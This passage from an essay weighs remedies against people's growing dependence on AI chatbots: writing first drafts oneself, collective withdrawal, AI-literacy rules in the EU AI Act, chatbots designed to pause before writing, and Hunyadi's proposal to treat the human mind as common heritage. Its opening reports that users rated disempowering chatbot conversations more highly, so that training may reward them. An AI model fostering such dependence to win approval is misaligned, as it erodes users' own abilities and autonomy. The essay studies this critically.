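Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This resembles the willing submission La Boétie described, and it creates a commercial problem because companies that train models on such ratings may reward the behaviour. The researchers offer another possible explanation, that people have a robust desire to defer. A thumbs-up might also mean only that the advice was useful.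 Users can also rate a script before they send it, whereas those who wrote "it wasn't me" realised this only after sending theirs.

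## De Diesbach's remedies and their limits

A useful remedy has to work before people send a chatbot's message, because those who write "it wasn't me" afterwards have noticed the problem too late. In his ADEB note, de Diesbach recommends such a remedy, though it is more an attitude than a programme. He writes that as machines master imitation and even optimisation, people should cultivate the ability to ask questions, to doubt and to give meaning. AI can help them explore possibilities, but they must decide why and for whom they create.

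This advice is only for users. De Diesbach also raises questions that companies or legislators would have to settle, but he does not answer them or say who should. He asks who is responsible when a generated work reproduces biases or infringes copyright, how anyone can guarantee transparency when artists and publishers have no control over the training data, and which safeguards would stop AI from standardising styles or pushing creators aside.

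Beyond the note, there is very little evidence of what remedies de Diesbach proposes. The publisher's description of his book with de Brabandère contains questions but no recommendations. delaware's *AI and ethics*, the summary of his podcast interview, offers no remedy beyond the hope that AI can bring social progress without sacrificing moral principles. Freeman credits him with the cause "Education for Everyone" but cites no text. Fourneret, not de Diesbach, concluded that digital technology shows a structure of servitude, with limits, and wanted the debate to turn to how people relate to their tools.

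There is no source for attributing digital sobriety, a school programme or design rules to de Diesbach, although his books may well contain all three. Each remedy can be linked to a remark in the note, but these links are reconstructions. Each would interrupt the progression from saving effort to becoming dependent at a different point.

### Writing the first draft oneself

Digital sobriety means deliberately limiting the use of digital tools to what one judges worthwhile. It is mainly a demand on users. De Diesbach comes closest to it when he insists that technology must remain a means, because people need to know what a tool is for to judge whether it is worth using.

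Sobriety usually has an environmental purpose, however. Berthoud, Lefèvre and Olivi (2025), in *Beaucoup de verrous, peu de leviers !* ("Many Locks, Few Levers!"), quote a definition from the French programme Alt-Impact, which asks people to question, individually and together, whether they need digital products and services. The goal is an absolute reduction in environmental damage. Someone who runs a small, efficient model on a laptop might pass that test and still let the model write every letter to their friends. To protect autonomy, sobriety has to address how much of the thinking people still do themselves.

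In her case, the practice could be writing a rough draft before she opens the chatbot, then asking for comments rather than a new version. This interrupts delegation, the second step of the argument, and, if she keeps it up, habit, the third. She also stays used to writing for herself, so doing without the tool is easier.

But she then loses much of the hour she wanted to save. In *Du sujet de droit au sujet libidinal*, the philosopher Mark Hunyadi (2019) says the reply "Yes, but it's so practical!" disarms criticism of digital technology. He notes that ordinary users kept connecting and handing over their data after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The letter writer has to resist that reply with every letter, even late at night. Some of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study could not do so for an hour,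 even under explicit instructions.

Abstaining is also easier for some people than for others. A courier who gets shifts through an app cannot give up the phone for a month. The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2024) makes this objection to withdrawing from digital life in *Digital ‘detox’ is a form of class privilege*, and draws attention to companies' strategies for maximising the time people spend online and the data they produce. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, grants that people may refuse smartphones, social media or the internet, but considers refusal an unreasonable sacrifice now that taking part in society increasingly requires them.

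Both objections seem stronger against giving up phones and platforms than against drafting one's own letters, which takes only time. But a nurse with two jobs has less time than a consultant, so the rule is not equally easy for everyone to follow.

### Leaving alone or leaving together

La Boétie's own remedy is withdrawal, and he addressed it to a whole people. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured how much it matters whether one person withdraws or everyone does. They offered American college students money to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. To leave while everyone else stayed, students wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the researchers asked about all the students leaving together, the average student was willing to pay $28 for everyone to leave TikTok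 and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

The second pair of figures suggests that much of the $59 was compensation for being left out while friends stayed on the platform, although the first pair alone would imply that students get a lot out of these platforms. This is fairly direct evidence that users of social networks are waiting for each other to leave. It also fits poorly with the title *Liker sa servitude*, since the average student would rather the platform went away and so does not seem to like serving it.

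The figures are only averages, and some students valued the platforms even when they took everyone into account. Four weeks is short, and students at one college are unusually dependent on the same social circle. The $10 for Instagram is also small enough that a different group of students might have produced the opposite result.

The result applies to some uses of AI tools more than others. It hardly applies to condolence letters, since the woman can stop using the tools even if nobody else does. It applies more at school if teachers grade pupils against each other, because a pupil who writes essays unaided may learn more but get a worse mark than classmates who hand in polished machine-written ones. All the pupils could prefer a class without chatbots and still use them. This is the same trap, except that pupils are kept in it by marks rather than friends. A teacher can quickly end it by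 having everyone write in the classroom.

The comparison fails in an important respect when applied to work. Translators may each use AI only because their competitors do, and they might all pay something for a general halt. But their clients get faster and cheaper translations, and would lose them if translators agreed to stop. Such an agreement would resemble a cartel more than an escape from servitude. When students leave TikTok together, the main losers outside the group are the company and its advertisers, whereas a collective withdrawal from AI in medicine could harm patients.

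Researchers could test this by asking students how much they would want to be paid to give up chatbots for a term on their own, and how much if everyone on the course gave them up too. If the two amounts were about the same, habit or plain usefulness would be the better explanation, and collective rules would do little to help.

### Teaching people to doubt

De Diesbach comes closest to discussing education when he appeals to questions and doubt, although he addresses individuals and does not mention schools. Schools could apply this idea by having pupils write a page by hand, compare it with a chatbot's version and defend each change they accept, if they can find the time. The exercise would interrupt delegation and weaken the fourth step by ensuring that pupils acquire the skill in the first place. It might also disrupt the fifth, because pupils who have compared the two versions better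 understand what they are choosing when they delegate.

Explaining the risk is easier than making people practise, but probably much less effective. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, the pupils who used the plain chatbot did not notice that they had learned less. A lesson on this risk might have made them suspicious, but it would not have taught them the mathematics.

European law has mostly taken the easier route. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, required organisations that supply AI systems or use them professionally to take measures to ensure, as far as they were able, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the systems on their behalf. The training had to suit people's existing knowledge and the setting in which they would use the system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty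 with a weaker provision, under which the Commission and the member states would encourage organisations to train people. Anyone relying on the original duty should check whether that change has become law.

Even the original wording does little against voluntary servitude. It does not cover the letter writer, who uses her chatbot privately. A school that uses AI would have to train the teachers who operate it, but Article 4 does not require lessons for pupils. The Act defines literacy as the skills and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. An employee can meet that definition and still go months without writing a paragraph unaided.

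### Building the pause into the product

Design ethics means building ethical aims, such as protecting users' autonomy, into a product from the start. This is the responsibility of companies, and of legislators if companies do not act on their own. De Diesbach's questions about transparency and safeguards suggest this approach, but he is concerned with artists' rights and with culture becoming uniform. Full disclosure of the training data would help an illustrator whose work a company had used, but it would not change how the woman writes to her friends.

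For her, a better safeguard would be a chatbot that asks what she remembers about the friend's father before it produces any text. Its main advantage over sobriety is that it interrupts delegation without relying on her willpower at eleven at night. The hints in Bastani and colleagues' safeguarded chatbot worked similarly and removed the harm to exam results. A second measure would let her take her stored letters and preferences to a competitor. This acts on the fourth step and, by making it easier to leave, reduces the company's power over her, which is what matters in Maas's account of domination.

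Companies have a reason to offer the second measure while they are trying to attract customers and to withhold it once they have them. They have less reason to offer the pause at either stage. Users in Sharma and colleagues' data gave better ratings to the conversations most likely to disempower them, so a company that adds questions may lose users to one that just writes the letter. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage, but legislators would then have to distinguish requests that deserve a pause, such as a letter of condolence, from those where it would only frustrate users, such as a parking appeal.

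An optional setting avoids this problem but has the least effect, because the people most likely to switch it on already want to write for themselves. It could still help them if they switch it on in the morning and it stays on through the evening.

### Hunyadi's declaration

In *Déclaration universelle des droits de l'esprit humain* ("Universal Declaration of the Rights of the Human Mind"), Hunyadi thinks the problem is too large for users or individual companies to solve. Inspired by the law of the sea, he proposes declaring the human mind part of the common heritage of humanity. The United Nations convention signed at Montego Bay in 1982 gave this status to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and a 2023 treaty extended protection to the genetic resources of the high seas.

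Common heritage, as Hunyadi explains it, belongs to everyone in general and no one in particular. It can be used but not privately owned. A company that wants to explore or mine the seabed, for example, must first get authorisation from an international authority. Hunyadi sees one large difference between the seabed and the mind. Both attract predators, but the mind is also attracted to what preys on it and struggles to resist.

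His case for acting at this level rests on what he calls the "Silicon syllogism". Technology has a greater hold on human life than ever before, and the market now steers its development. Private technology companies therefore set the agenda for the human condition. Hunyadi regards this as a description of the facts that has no rational justification, and as a self-fulfilling prophecy. He adds that people increasingly have to go through digital systems to reach their bank, the tax office or one another, often with no alternative. They must first do what the system requires, since smiling at a cash machine, for example, does not produce money.

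The proposal addresses the companies' power and the lack of alternatives, where it can do more than sobriety or education. A right to deal with the tax office without a computer, for instance, would fit its purpose well. But since no treaty will make the woman write her own first draft, the proposal does not address the early steps of the argument.

The analogy with the sea is weaker for authorisation. Mining happens at a known place, and an inspector can tell whether it has started, but it is much less clear what counts as exploiting a mind, since teachers, novelists and advertisers all try to change what people think. An authority that licensed such influence would need great power over what people may read and hear, and on the republican view that power would itself be domination unless citizens could control it. It also sounds odd to say that a person's mind belongs to no one in particular.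 Hunyadi opens with a passage from John Dewey on how a taste for flowers grows only in a world where others have already appreciated them. This suggests a more plausible reading, on which humanity would hold in common the surroundings in which minds develop, and each person would keep her own mind.

The process is also slow. The United Nations declared the seabed common heritage in a 1970 resolution, but the convention did not come into force until 1994. The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, was not a party to it then.

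### Paternalism and lost benefits

Critics can also call compulsory measures paternalistic, meaning that they restrict people's choices for their own good. If the letter writer, an adult, has thought about it and prefers an hour with her children to an hour with a blank page, it is hard to see what entitles a legislator to overrule her. The example of La Boétie's horse does not settle this, because a legislator can be as wrong about other people's contentment as they are themselves.

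Bursztyn's result partly answers the charge of paternalism. Where most people would themselves pay for everyone to stop, a common rule helps them get what they want. But the rule still coerces the minority who would rather carry on. The answer also applies only where someone has shown that such a trap exists, which this experiment did for two social networks and not for chatbots.

The benefits that people would give up are real too. A man writing in his third language might not send a condolence letter without a chatbot's help, and a mandatory pause would burden him more than a fluent writer. Contractor and Reyes's students learned more with AI than without it. CPCP (2024), a Belgian civic-education association, acknowledges the many contributions of digital technology in its booklet on digital sobriety. Hunyadi grants that AI could help the mind flourish as never before, and denies only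 that things are currently heading that way.

These drawbacks matter least for rules that a small group can try and then drop. For example, a class can write without chatbots for a term, compare its results with those of a class that still uses them, and start using them again if the pupils are no better off.
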